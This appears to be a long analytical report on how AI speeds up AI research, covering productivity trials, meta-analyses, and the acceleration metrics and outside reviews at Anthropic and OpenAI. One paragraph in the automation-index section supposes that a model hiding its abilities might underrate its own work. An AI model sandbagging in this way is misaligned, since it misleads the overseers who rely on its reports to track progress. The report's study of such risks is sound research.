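The ratio for the date compares two beliefs held by the same people, who may misremember early 2025. METR's trials partly support it, because the 1.22x for returning developers is 1.45 times the first trial's 0.84x. But the second trial's interval includes 1x, or no effect, and only ten of the original sixteen developers returned.

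The ratio depends on which of METR's three value questions one uses. Their medians ranged from 1.4x to 2x, so the ratio could be between 1.5 and 2.1. The reconciliation uses the 2x median because METR asked that question about both dates.

The ratio of 1.04 is surprisingly close to 1, given how different the two groups were. The trial's developers knew their code unusually well, which should have made AI less useful to them. They were also estimating time saved rather than value, which should have raised their estimates. These two effects may have cancelled out.

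Measurements support about a third of the gap, and nearly all the rest depends on the respondents' own answers. The biggest unknown is whether people misjudged AI's help in 2026 as badly as the trial's developers did in 2025. An answer of 2x for March 2026 means a true gain of about 1.3x if they did, or 2x if people have become accurate. Neither study can settle this, because METR did not measure how fast the survey's respondents worked.

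### Studies paid for by sellers

Companies that sell AI ran or paid for the studies behind five of the eight estimates in the first table, alone or with others. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), a review of AI in software development, describes GitHub's Copilot trials as methodologically rigorous but advises readers to consider who funded them. It raises the same concern about McKinsey, which publishes estimates of AI's effect on productivity and sells advice on adopting AI.

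A company that studies its own staff usually holds the raw data and can decide what outsiders see. Microsoft held the records of its developers' work in Cui's study, and Google studied its own engineers using its own tools. Anthropic controls the records behind its count of merged code. Peng and Demirer worked on both Copilot studies, the freelancer trial and the study of three companies, so the two results are less independent than they look.

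Some results never become public. Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 uplift studies with the researchers who ran them. Nine were public and four were under review, but the researchers did not expect to publish the other three, for proprietary or security reasons. Many of the 16 concerned biological risks, where secrecy can be justified, so the missing results weren't necessarily unfavourable to AI companies.

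Direct evidence that results differ by funder is harder to find. In the table, the three trials that involved sellers found speedups or output gains of 1.26x to 2.3x, while METR's two found 0.84x and 1.22x. But those trials also differ in dates, tasks and participants. Maier and colleagues tested whether six study characteristics explained the studies' results, and Coupé and Wu (2025) tested four in *The Impact of Generative AI on Productivity*, but neither team included the funder.

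Sellers of AI tools have an incentive to publish large gains, so it is reasonable to suspect that their studies report larger speedups than independent ones. Individual studies don't show a clear pattern. The interval around Google's estimate includes zero effect, and Anthropic's trial with a new programming library found no clear speedup and worse learning, although the assistant used a competitor's model. The two studies that raise Maier and colleagues' average the most are laboratory experiments by university researchers. Testing the suspicion would require several seller-funded and independent trials of the same tool on similar tasks.

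### Funnel plots and missing studies

Studies that find small or unclear effects may also go unpublished because people are less interested in publishing them. This *publication bias* can exaggerate the average published estimate even if every published study is honest.

Suppose AI saves 10% of the time on every task. A hundred small studies each have a standard error of 15 percentage points, and ten large ones each have a standard error of 3. If all of them are published, the small studies' estimates scatter widely around 10%, and the large studies' estimates cluster near it. On a graph with the estimated effect on the horizontal axis and precision on the vertical axis, the points form an upside-down funnel.

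If journals accept only statistically significant savings, a small study has to find a saving of at least 29% to be published. About 10 in 100 do so by luck, and those ten find an average saving of about 36%. Nine of the ten large studies are still published, with an average close to 10%. This leaves the lower left of the funnel empty, and the simple average of the 19 published studies is 24%, more than twice the true effect.

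A *small-study effect* is the tendency for smaller studies to report larger effects. Publication bias is one possible cause. Another plausible cause in this field is that AI may really help more with the short, tidy tasks used in laboratory experiments, which are usually small. Either could produce a lopsided funnel plot, so the plot can't distinguish between them.

Researchers use several methods to test and correct for publication bias. *Egger's test* checks whether effects grow with the standard error. *Trim-and-fill* estimates how many studies are missing from one side of the funnel and adds imaginary ones to balance it. Coupé and Wu fitted a line relating each estimate to its standard error and used it to predict what a perfectly precise study would find. This lowered their pooled gain from 16.7% to 7.4%, but when they used the square of the standard error, the gain returned to 16.7%.

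Coupé and Wu prefer the higher figure because the convention is to use the squared version when the first correction gives an effect above zero. But the first correction fits their data considerably better by the statistic they use to choose between other models. Its estimate of 7.4% therefore deserves more attention than they give it in their paper, which concludes that there is little evidence of serious publication bias.

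### What the meta-analyses found

A *meta-analysis* pools results from many studies into an average. The table gives *I²*, the estimated share of the variation between results that is due to real differences between studies rather than chance.

| Meta-analysis | Evidence | Pooled effect | I² | Checks for publication bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coupé and Wu, May 2025 | 1,161 estimates from 41 of 45 workplace studies | 17% higher productivity | 99.9% | 7.4% or 16.7%, depending on the correction |
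| Maier and colleagues, May 2026 | 16 estimates from 14 coding studies | *g* = 0.33 (0.09 to 0.58) | 99% | Egger's test significant, trim-and-fill adds no studies |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, October 2026 | 1,955 estimates from 420 papers on many kinds of work | *g* = 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) | 92.9% | Egger's test significant, trim-and-fill adds no studies |

All three found a positive average effect. Maier and colleagues think the asymmetry in their funnel plot may reflect real differences between studies. Vaccaro and colleagues are more cautious. Their trim-and-fill analysis found no missing studies, but they say this doesn't fully resolve the concern about publication bias.

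Pooled estimates are smaller than the figures people tend to quote. Twenty of the studies in Coupé and Wu's sample gave a percentage gain in their abstracts, and these gains averaged 33%, about twice the pooled estimate. The choice of weights matters even more. Coupé and Wu's 1,161 estimates average 26% with equal weights, but 1.5% if one assumes a single true effect and weights each estimate by its precision. They reject that assumption because the studies vary so much, which seems right, but this variation also makes any single average hard to use.

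### Problems with a pooled average

Suppose one study finds that AI quadruples lines of code and another finds that it saves no time. Their average, 2.5x, describes neither the change in code written nor the change in time spent. Coupé and Wu's 17% has a milder form of this problem. After adjusting for other characteristics, they estimate a gain of 22.5% for measures of quantity, such as speed, and 8% for measures of quality. The difference isn't statistically significant, but a manager would still want to know the two estimates separately.

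Converting results to standard deviations doesn't make gains in speed, accuracy and creative quality equivalent, as Vaccaro and colleagues point out. It can also make identical speedups look different. Suppose AI cuts the average time for a task from 100 minutes to 80, a speedup of 1.25x. If individual times have a standard deviation of 10 minutes, the effect size *g* is 2. If the standard deviation is 80 minutes, *g* is 0.25.

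A narrow confidence interval around a pooled average can also make the effect in any one setting seem more certain than it is. Maier and colleagues' interval of 0.09 to 0.58 describes the average across settings. If effects follow a normal distribution and vary between settings as much as Maier and colleagues estimate, the true effect in a new setting could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.6 to 1.3. An AI company therefore can't infer from the average alone whether a tool will speed up its own researchers.

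### Better ways to combine studies

Wittig and colleagues thought a statistical meta-analysis of coding assistants was not yet feasible because the papers they reviewed used 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes. Even "task completion time" could mean seconds, a percentage change or a rating on an agreement scale. They instead counted how many results were positive, negative, mixed or neutral. This avoids averaging measures that aren't comparable, but it gives a 2% gain the same weight as a 200% gain.

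One compromise is to pool only studies that measure the same quantity and test AI tools of similar capability. Trials that timed people on assigned tasks with the tools of 2022 to 2024 could form one group, trials on people's own tasks with the agents of late 2025 another, and surveys about value in 2026 a third. Some groups would contain only two or three studies, so it would be better to list their results than to average them.

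Preregistration, which means publishing the plan for an analysis before doing it, limits the choices researchers can make after seeing the results. Maier's team and Vaccaro's both preregistered their analyses. Choices about which outcome to use can matter a lot. When a study reported several outcomes, Maier's team preferred commits, so their average used the figure for commits from Cui's study instead of the larger one for pull requests.

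Shared data would let reviewers include more studies and calculate the same quantity for each. Maier and colleagues excluded 29 reports because they didn't include enough statistics. They wrote to researchers whose studies were otherwise eligible, but none supplied the missing numbers. Published task times would also let others check results or convert them into speedup factors.

AI tools change so quickly that a review can be out of date when it appears. A *living review* addresses this by adding new studies regularly. For example, *LLAMA LIMA* (2026), a living review of AI and learning mathematics, added five studies in one update, and its pooled effect fell by 0.05 standard deviations. Numbered versions let readers see such changes. Imas also updates his summary of productivity research as new studies appear, but he describes each one without calculating an average.

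Vaccaro and colleagues have automated the process with AI agents that search for papers, decide which ones qualify and extract the numbers. The analysis reruns on a schedule. A second AI system, from another company, agreed with 90% of the abstract decisions it checked and 83% of the full-paper decisions. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, but they regard this as a sanity check and call for larger independent audits.

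Their review includes only peer-reviewed work, so it reflects new tools more slowly than its schedule suggests. Eight of the 14 productivity studies in Maier and colleagues' analysis, including METR's first trial, were not peer-reviewed. A living review of AI's effect on research would probably need to include such studies and show their results separately.

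## What AI companies report about their own acceleration

Figures that AI companies publish about their own research are hard to combine with trial results, because the company figures have no control group and each company measures something different. Anthropic reports how much of its research Claude leads, and tests whether its overall pace of progress has doubled. OpenAI reports how long its agents run and how often they succeed.

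### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, proposed three things for AI companies to track: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their computing power. To measure the first, Anthropic built a prototype called the R&D Automation Index.

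According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic started from internal work records, including Slack messages, and had Claude models rate research and development tasks on a scale of automation levels designed by Epoch AI, from AL0 to AL5. The index is the share of the work that reaches a given level. Raj's *AI is now building AI* defines the main levels and gives the August 2026 results used to calculate the table.

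| Level | What AI does | Share of the work in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 to AL2 | Nothing at AL0, and less than AL3 at the levels between | Under 10% |
| AL3, "collaborates" | Large chunks of the work, under close human direction | Over 64% |
| AL4, "leads" | Most of a task from a high-level prompt, while a person supervises | 26% |
| AL5 | Everything from finding the problem to deploying the solution | None |

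In February, the share at AL4 had been under 1%. Anthropic also said that about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on its most-used internal platform.

### Why a share of work isn't a speedup

If Claude did 26% of the old work without taking any of the staff's time, and didn't help with the rest, the staff would finish their old tasks in 74% of the time, a speedup of 1.35x. The general formula is Amdahl's law. If AI speeds up a share *s* of the work by a factor *k*, the speedup for all of it is

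1 / (1 − *s* + *s*/*k*)

The index gives a value for *s* but not for *k*. If *s* is 90%, the share of work that AI at least collaborates on, the overall speedup is 1.18x if AI makes that work 1.2 times as fast, and 5.3x if it makes it ten times as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports an example of this law at Anthropic, where human code review became the constraint as Claude wrote more of the code.

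The share of work led by Claude can also rise without anyone's existing work getting faster. If a team that does 100 pieces of work by hand adds 35 that Claude leads, the share rises from zero to 26%. The index would be the same whether the extra work is valuable or consists of Cadillac tasks.

The jump from under 1% to 26% in six months looks dramatic partly because AL4 is a fixed threshold. If AI's role in different tasks varies along a bell curve, with 1% of tasks above the threshold, shifting the curve up by 1.7 standard deviations would put 26% above it, and a second equal shift would put about 85% above it. Steady progress would therefore look like a sudden takeoff followed by a plateau. The index is a reasonable way to track how far people have handed over the work, which matters for oversight, but estimating speed also requires data on time or output.

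### Claude as the rater

Claude can rate its own contribution in far more records than people could read, but any consistent error in its ratings biases the result. If Claude wrongly rated a fifth of the collaborative work as AI-led, a true AI-led share of 10% would be measured as 26%.

A rater this generous would have put about 18% of February's work at AL4 even if AI led none of it, provided that AI already collaborated on most of it. Judging by the actual February figure, Claude probably wasn't giving out the higher rating freely, if Anthropic rated both months in the same way. But the records may have changed too. When agents write more of the messages and summaries, their accounts can leave out a researcher's corrections, and a decision two people make over lunch may not be recorded.

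A model that was hiding its abilities might also give its own work lower ratings, because the index is supposed to show how close AI is to building its own successor. Nothing in the published figures suggests that Claude did this. Human raters could check a random sample of the records for both kinds of error, and Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators based at the company monitor such metrics.

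### Anthropic's doubling test

Anthropic's other measurement is closer to research acceleration. In its models' system cards, Anthropic assesses whether there has been a "sustained, AI-attributable doubling" of its overall pace of progress, a threshold also used in its safety policy. The table shows its conclusions during 2026.

| Date | Document | Anthropic's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| April | System card for Mythos Preview | Well short of a doubling, with the gains mostly in engineering |
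| July | System card for Opus 5 | Threshold not crossed |
| August | Risk report | Threshold not reached |
| 9 November | System card for Mythos 5.2 | Threshold not met by this model, though uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amendment to its prospectus | Threshold met, based on expected future models and the overall rate of progress |

In July, Anthropic also judged that Opus 5 was "not close to substituting for our Research Scientists and Engineers". That is a different test, since a model can speed up a team a lot without being able to replace anyone on it. Zinner reports that an amendment to the prospectus had warned before the November change that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold.

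One input to the April conclusion was an index that combines many benchmark results into one score. *Over eight months of progress in two* discusses the trends that Anthropic published with Mythos Preview. They depend heavily on where the faster period is assumed to begin:

| Start of the faster period | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86x |
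| Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28x |

Scores read off Anthropic's graph give a different estimate, with progress about three times as fast as before. Mythos Preview seems to have scored about eight points more than Opus 4.6, which came out two months earlier. At the old rate, that gain would have taken six months. The graph has so few models after the break that a small error in one score can change the estimate a lot.

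None of these ratios looks "well short" of two. Anthropic's conclusion in April must therefore have depended mainly on whether the faster pace would last and how much of it AI had caused. Outsiders can't check either because, as Kwa points out, the company hasn't published its method. It has shown reviewers somewhat more. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists a nonpublic supplement to the February 2026 risk report, which included results from Anthropic's internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

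How much of the acceleration came from AI is disputed. After its outside assessment, METR guessed that AI accounted for most of it. According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it, though their analysis doesn't determine AI's share. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* adds that the two economists found each unit of progress had become more expensive.

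Anthropic also acknowledged in its amended prospectus that it hadn't always recognised a significant acceleration immediately and might fail to recognise a future one in time, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. In early November, McCandlish promised a report with the company's own analysis, including where it stands against its safety policy.

### From researchers' output to overall pace

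Anthropic's researchers could be more than twice as productive while its overall pace rises by much less. A team that designs and codes experiments three times as fast still has to wait for chips to run them. Kwa uses weights that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, suggested for the two inputs:

overall pace = (labor)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45

Labor here means serial researcher uplift, as if everyone worked faster at everything. Extra computing power doesn't count towards the threshold, so the compute term stays at 1. Kwa's simplest estimate of researcher uplift, derived from the eightfold rise in code, is 2.83x, which gives an overall speedup of 2.83^0.55, or 1.77x. Doubling the overall pace would take a researcher uplift of 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5x.

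The weights are suggested rather than measured, and other values change the answer considerably. In the table, 1.6x is the uplift implied by Rush's corrections to the code count, 2.5x is Kwa's central estimate, and 4x is the median answer in Anthropic's staff poll.

| Researcher uplift | Overall pace if labor's weight is 0.4 | If it is 0.55 | If it is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6x | 1.21x | 1.30x | 1.39x |
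| 2.5x | 1.44x | 1.66x | 1.90x |
| 2.83x | 1.52x | 1.77x | 2.07x |
| 4x | 1.74x | 2.14x | 2.64x |
| Uplift needed to double the pace | 5.7x | 3.5x | 2.7x |

With Greenblatt's weights, the staff poll implies slightly more than a doubling, which conflicts with Anthropic's April conclusion. Staff may have overstated their gains, or labor may matter less than the formula assumes. The poll was also about a brand-new model, which had not had much time to affect the company's progress.

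The formula also assumes that labor can replace computing power fairly easily (an elasticity of substitution of 1). If the elasticity were one half, with the same weights, 2.83 times the labor would raise the pace only 1.55 times. Doubling the pace would take 11 times the labor, and no amount of labor could raise it more than about 2.2 times. An elasticity of one half may be too pessimistic, since better researchers also find ways to get more from each chip, but nobody has established the true value.

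Kwa doesn't find the lower overall figure reassuring. Computing power is tripling every year, which by the same formula multiplies total research input by 3^0.45, or about 1.6. He calculates that if computing power grew eightfold over two years while researcher uplift reached 3.5x, progress would be 5.1 times as fast before the threshold applied. That probably overstates the change in pace, because research problems also get harder, so some of the added input only maintains the old rate of progress. But he is right that a test restricted to AI's contribution can leave out much of the growth in capabilities.

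### OpenAI's research intern

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. The definition doesn't specify how often the system has to succeed or how much direction it may need, so the goal is fairly easy to claim. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

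The announcement came with several measurements:

| Measure | Result | Difficulty in reading it as a speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' running time | 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday by mid-August, up from less than one before June | Includes runs that fail or that nobody needed |
| Use of agents, at the prices OpenAI charges customers | Over $600 a day for the median researcher, over $7,000 at the 90th percentile | A cost, not an output |
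| Experiments per active experimenter | In August, the highest since tracking began in January 2025 | Computing power grew too |
| Posts in a main technical support channel | Fell during 2026 | Unclear how much time researchers saved |

The 3.1 figure is the easiest to misread. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* correctly describes it as the amount of work OpenAI hands to agents, not the number of researchers those agents could replace. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise more slowly than these metrics because the tasks that are hardest to automate become the bottleneck.

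OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of research work. Code was the largest category in January, and by August technical help and experiment monitoring had grown noticeably. High-level planning remained a tiny part. This fits the view that agents mostly help with engineering, but the share of output may understate their help with planning, because a decision about what to study next takes far fewer words than the code to study it.

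The most informative measurement is how often agents succeeded at tasks researchers gave them. An AI classifier judged the outcomes, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long they would take a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

Those success rates leave out tasks whose outcome was unclear. If 60 of 100 tasks succeed, 20 fail and 20 are unclear, the reported rate is 75%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 60% to 80%. Researchers also gave agents harder tasks over time, so agents may have improved more than the rates indicate.

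An intervention doesn't necessarily take much of a researcher's time. She might spend 15 minutes describing a six-hour task, correct the agent twice for ten minutes each time and take 25 minutes to check the result. She would spend one hour in total, a 6x speedup in human attention. If she had to watch the whole run to know when to step in, she might save no time. An estimate of uplift would need the length of the interventions, which OpenAI's chart doesn't include.

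Any later trend at OpenAI will also reflect its safety decisions. In July and August, it paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It then restricted work with its Astra model on 7 August, and computing power for Astra-class experiments fell by another 59% within a week. Increased work on other models offset about 85% of that fall. The change would therefore have been missed in a measure of total computing power, and anyone tracking Astra's progress might have concluded that AI had become less useful to researchers.

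### Naam's sceptical reading

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, futurist and science fiction writer Ramez Naam notes that OpenAI's agents succeeded without human help only 86% of the time on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. He estimates that the task length at which they succeeded 80% of the time was roughly 15 minutes over the first seven months of 2026, with July's figure similar to the average.

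Mythos Preview succeeded on 80% of tasks of about three hours in METR's coding benchmark. Extrapolating from other benchmark scores, Naam would expect OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to reach about four hours, which is 16 times his figure of 15 minutes for real research tasks. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid progress, implied 11 hours by July 2026, or 44 times his figure. Naam concludes that actual research is at least ten times harder for AI than benchmarks suggest, and that OpenAI is far from research that runs without people.

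Naam acknowledges that the comparison involves different kinds of tasks. A benchmark task comes with clear instructions and an automatic score, while a researcher may give an agent a vague request and refine it after seeing the first attempt. Counting every refinement as a failure makes the agent look worse than it is. His reading and OpenAI's claim that success rates rose could also both be true if agents improved mainly at tasks where people helped.

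His figure is good evidence that agents could not yet run long research projects unaided, but weak evidence about uplift, because the six-hour task in the example would count against the agent even though the agent saved the researcher five hours.

### Later figures from OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind published a similar chart when it released Gemini Argon, but it covered only one period. OpenAI updated its own chart in November with a longer series and a revised method. Naam calculates an 80% success rate at about 9 minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI. He adjusted OpenAI's own figure upward to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faulty tools. The change from 15 minutes in September to 16 in November therefore can't be read as progress. The two companies' numbers also don't show whose agents are better, because their researchers may delegate different kinds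 of work.

Naam considers Anthropic's disclosure irresponsibly thin by comparison. The criticism is fair on how well agents do on real tasks, where OpenAI has published much more. But Anthropic's doubling test addresses overall pace, which OpenAI's charts don't.

In late November, OpenAI released a measure that comes closer to tracking the pace of progress. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that the company showed how its models' perplexity had improved over time in pretraining (the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text). Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. OpenAI called on other companies to publish the same figures and proposed using them to pace development. Perplexity is harder to influence through the choice of tasks than a benchmark index, but it misses improvements from later training and also falls when a company simply uses more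 computing power.

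## What a credible measurement inside an AI company requires

Outsiders can't check most of the figures that AI companies publish about their own research. On 5 November 2026, METR published its attempt to measure Anthropic's acceleration from inside the company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work ran from 12 August to 29 October and occupied the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time METR employees. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis.

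In a passage that thezvi reproduces, METR says the evidence it saw included benchmark scores for unreleased models, past gains in training efficiency, computing power, headcount, records of which staff produced which advances, code counts, spending on agents and staff surveys. METR also held about fifteen interviews. In a few cases, Anthropic considered information too sensitive to show METR.

METR's overall judgment is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about 2x as fast as in the period from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised by 1.3x or 3x. This estimate includes progress from all causes, so it doesn't isolate how much AI speeds up researchers. The table gives the calculations behind it, as reported by Bot Mutiny and, for the last row, Infobae.

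| Analysis of benchmark scores | New pace relative to the old one |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate, for Anthropic's models | 1.9x (95% interval 1.5x to 2.8x) |
| The same, with other choices in the analysis | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4x |
| Anthropic's earlier figure, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7x |

Some ways of analyzing the data show almost no acceleration, so the confidence interval understates the uncertainty at the low end. METR suggests the 1.4x may have arisen because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR also warns that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

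METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2 times the old one, so AI has multiplied it by 2/1.2, or about 1.7. Under Anthropic's July safety policy, the threshold is a doubled pace that is plausibly attributable to AI, and Cotra concludes from METR's findings that Anthropic has already crossed it. A factor of 1.7 would not meet a threshold that required AI alone to double the pace.

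The 80% figure is a judgment that METR calls substantially uncertain. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) didn't cause the acceleration. That doesn't rule out faster growth in other inputs, such as data or staff, and METR thinks causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025. It saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress within twelve months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more, so a longer investigation might have changed it again.

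### The redacted evidence

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted information and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. According to thezvi, the redactions removed the analysis of bottlenecks and the detailed description of METR's data.

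Readers can check the scores of released models. thezvi notes that from those scores alone, one could argue that progress jumped with Mythos Preview and otherwise continued at its old rate. Including three unreleased models, whose training The Indian Express says ended between July and October, strengthens the case for a lasting acceleration. But readers can't test those models or see most of the reasoning about how much of the acceleration AI caused.

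Readers also can't tell whether the hidden evidence would convince them. METR acknowledges that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and an Associated Press story republished by NewsBreak mentions disagreements within METR's team. thezvi wants Congress to obtain the full report. Giving even one more independent group access to the report would help, because that group could say whether METR's conclusions follow from the evidence without publishing any of it.

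The assessment did show why outside access matters. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version described the speedup from AI as significant but less than twofold. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it considered a true factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was accurate as a central estimate, but it hid how close that estimate was to the twofold threshold. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research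 group says*.

A company's formal right to remove text is a poor predictor of how much it will remove. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review, but it redacted nothing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers four companies, states that they redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. The November assessment was probably harder to publish because the data that explain a speedup could also help a competitor achieve one.

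Three weeks before the November assessment came out, Anthropic announced tighter limits on what it can redact from METR's other work at the company. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams, though not to model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and its practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can challenge in public. METR had proposed that developers also allow private staff interviews and timely publication. Anthropic's terms are a clear improvement, but their value depends on how narrow the redactions are in practice. An evaluator could also state whether each piece of redacted evidence raised or lowered its estimate.

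### Data that companies could publish

Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies for three kinds of data that they think companies could feasibly share:

- **Growth in algorithmic efficiency.** Efficiency rises when a company needs less training compute to reach the same capability. The computing power needed to match GPT-2, a model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 by 2026, or about 2.5 times a year. Figures from inside companies would help separate better research from more chips.
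- **Research spending by input.** The inputs are people, data, computing power for experiments and computing power for running AI on research work. If a company spends sensibly, an input's share of the budget is a rough guide to how much progress depends on it. Such data could replace the suggested weights for labor and computing power that Kwa used.
- **The share of technical advances that AI produces.** This is closer to research than a count of code, but someone has to decide what counts as an advance and who deserves the credit.

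They want these data to estimate how strong the feedback loop is between better AI and faster research. *Self-sustaining acceleration* occurs if this loop makes progress speed up without any growth in staff, computing power or other outside inputs. Improvements usually get harder to find, which works against this acceleration.

Suppose that each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes twice as much research as the one before and raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by five points. For progress to keep the same pace, those five points must double research productivity, so each point must raise it by about 15% (a factor of 2^(1/5)). If each point raises productivity by only 9%, five points raise it 1.54-fold, and the next doubling takes 1.3 times as long (2/1.54). If each point raises it by 20%, the next doubling takes only 0.8 times as long, and progress accelerates.

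These numbers only illustrate the mechanism and may differ from the paper's inputs.

Cunningham and colleagues also calibrate the threshold at about 15% per point. They roughly estimate from the uplift AI engineers report that the actual return has been around 9% since coding agents appeared. On these figures, the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration.

The 9% figure is only as reliable as the uplift data behind it. The table shows the return at different uplift figures, assuming capability rose by 15 points over the period.

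| Uplift over 15 points | Where the figure comes from | Return per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6x | Rush's corrections to Anthropic's code count | 3.2% |
| 2.5x | Kwa's central estimate | 6.3% |
| 4x | Anthropic's staff poll | 9.7% |
| 8x | Anthropic's code count, taken at face value | 14.9% |

Anyone who treated the code count as a measure of research productivity would conclude that Anthropic was already at the threshold. An average can also hide a recent change. If the return is 5% on the first ten points and 17% on the last five, the average is about 9%, even though the latest points are above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues see ample evidence that the return has been rising, and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

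Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a similar condition and proposes measuring its parts separately: the gain in research productivity that better AI could bring; the share of that gain that survives review, testing and training to reach the next model; the length of a development cycle; and how quickly progress gets harder. If a point of capability could add 12% to productivity, three quarters of that gain reaches the next model, and progress gets 15% harder per point, the ratio of feedback to difficulty is 0.09/0.15, or 0.6. Gains compound only if the ratio is above 1.

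Burtsev points out that fast progress doesn't prove that the acceleration is feeding on itself, since a company can also speed up by buying chips or hiring people. METR's 2x figure is therefore not enough to show that it will. Showing this requires estimates across several generations of models.

Some checks don't need a company's cooperation. In a note published by METR, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush examine whether public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms show an acceleration. These records can't isolate one company's research, but they aren't subject to its redactions.

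### Nine requirements

Each requirement in the table follows from a problem with an existing measurement.

| Requirement | Problem that shows the need for it |
|---|---|
| A named quantity | Anthropic's fourfold staff estimate could refer to speed, output or extra staff |
| A fixed baseline | Anthropic's index showed an acceleration of 1.86x or 4.28x, depending on the starting model |
| Output weighted by value | Merged code rose eightfold at Anthropic while its pace of progress roughly doubled |
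| Computing power held constant or modelled | OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments, but they also had more computing power |
| Random or staggered access | Developers who adopted AI at one company were already more productive than their colleagues |
| Blind grading | The reviewers who rejected two agent-written papers knew that AI had written them |
| Repeated measurement | Published estimates of Anthropic's acceleration rose from at least 1.5x to 1.9x in six weeks |
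| Outside access | Anthropic's public August report hid how close its estimate was to two |
| Redaction rules agreed in advance | Readers can't see most of the evidence behind METR's conclusions |

A good definition describes two situations that someone could compare. Redwood Research suggests defining serial uplift by asking how much faster all technical staff would have to work without AI for Anthropic to be indifferent to losing its AI tools. The question is hard to answer, but everyone would be estimating the same quantity.

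Choosing a baseline is hard because progress can accelerate for reasons unrelated to AI's help with research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability metrics, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. A company that used a baseline from before those models could mistake the effects of a new training method for the effects of AI assistance. Epoch AI compared several possible trends by how well they predicted data not used to fit them. A company could go further by fixing the baseline period, the benchmarks and the type of trend before its next model is ready.

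### Releasing a new model to teams at random dates

Suppose a company has 60 research teams and expects a new internal model in a month. Each team lists the milestones it might reach in the next sixteen weeks, making the list longer than it expects to finish. One milestone might be finding out whether a new mix of training data lowers a small model's error by 2%, with a clear "no" counting as success. Research leads from other teams assign each milestone a value in points. An outside evaluator stores the lists and the analysis plan, then randomly picks the date each team will get the new model.

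| Weeks | Teams with the new model | Teams with the old model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 0 | 60 |
| 5 to 8 | 15 | 45 |
| 9 to 12 | 30 | 30 |
| 13 to 16 | 45 | 15 |

Nobody has to work without AI, so this design avoids the refusals that weakened METR's second trial. Each team's computing budget stays the same throughout and includes the chips that run its agents. Graders judge the results without knowing which team produced them, when, or with which model. They give partial credit because the analysis uses the logarithm of each team's points, and zero has no logarithm.

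The analysis compares each team with itself in earlier weeks and with other teams in the same weeks. Suppose the log of a team's four-week score still has a standard deviation of 0.5 after these comparisons. With this schedule, the standard error of the new model's effect is 0.5/√18.75, or about 0.115, where 18.75 measures how much access varies after allowing for differences between teams and between periods. If teams with the new model score 1.4 times as many points, the 95% interval runs from about 1.1x to 1.8x.

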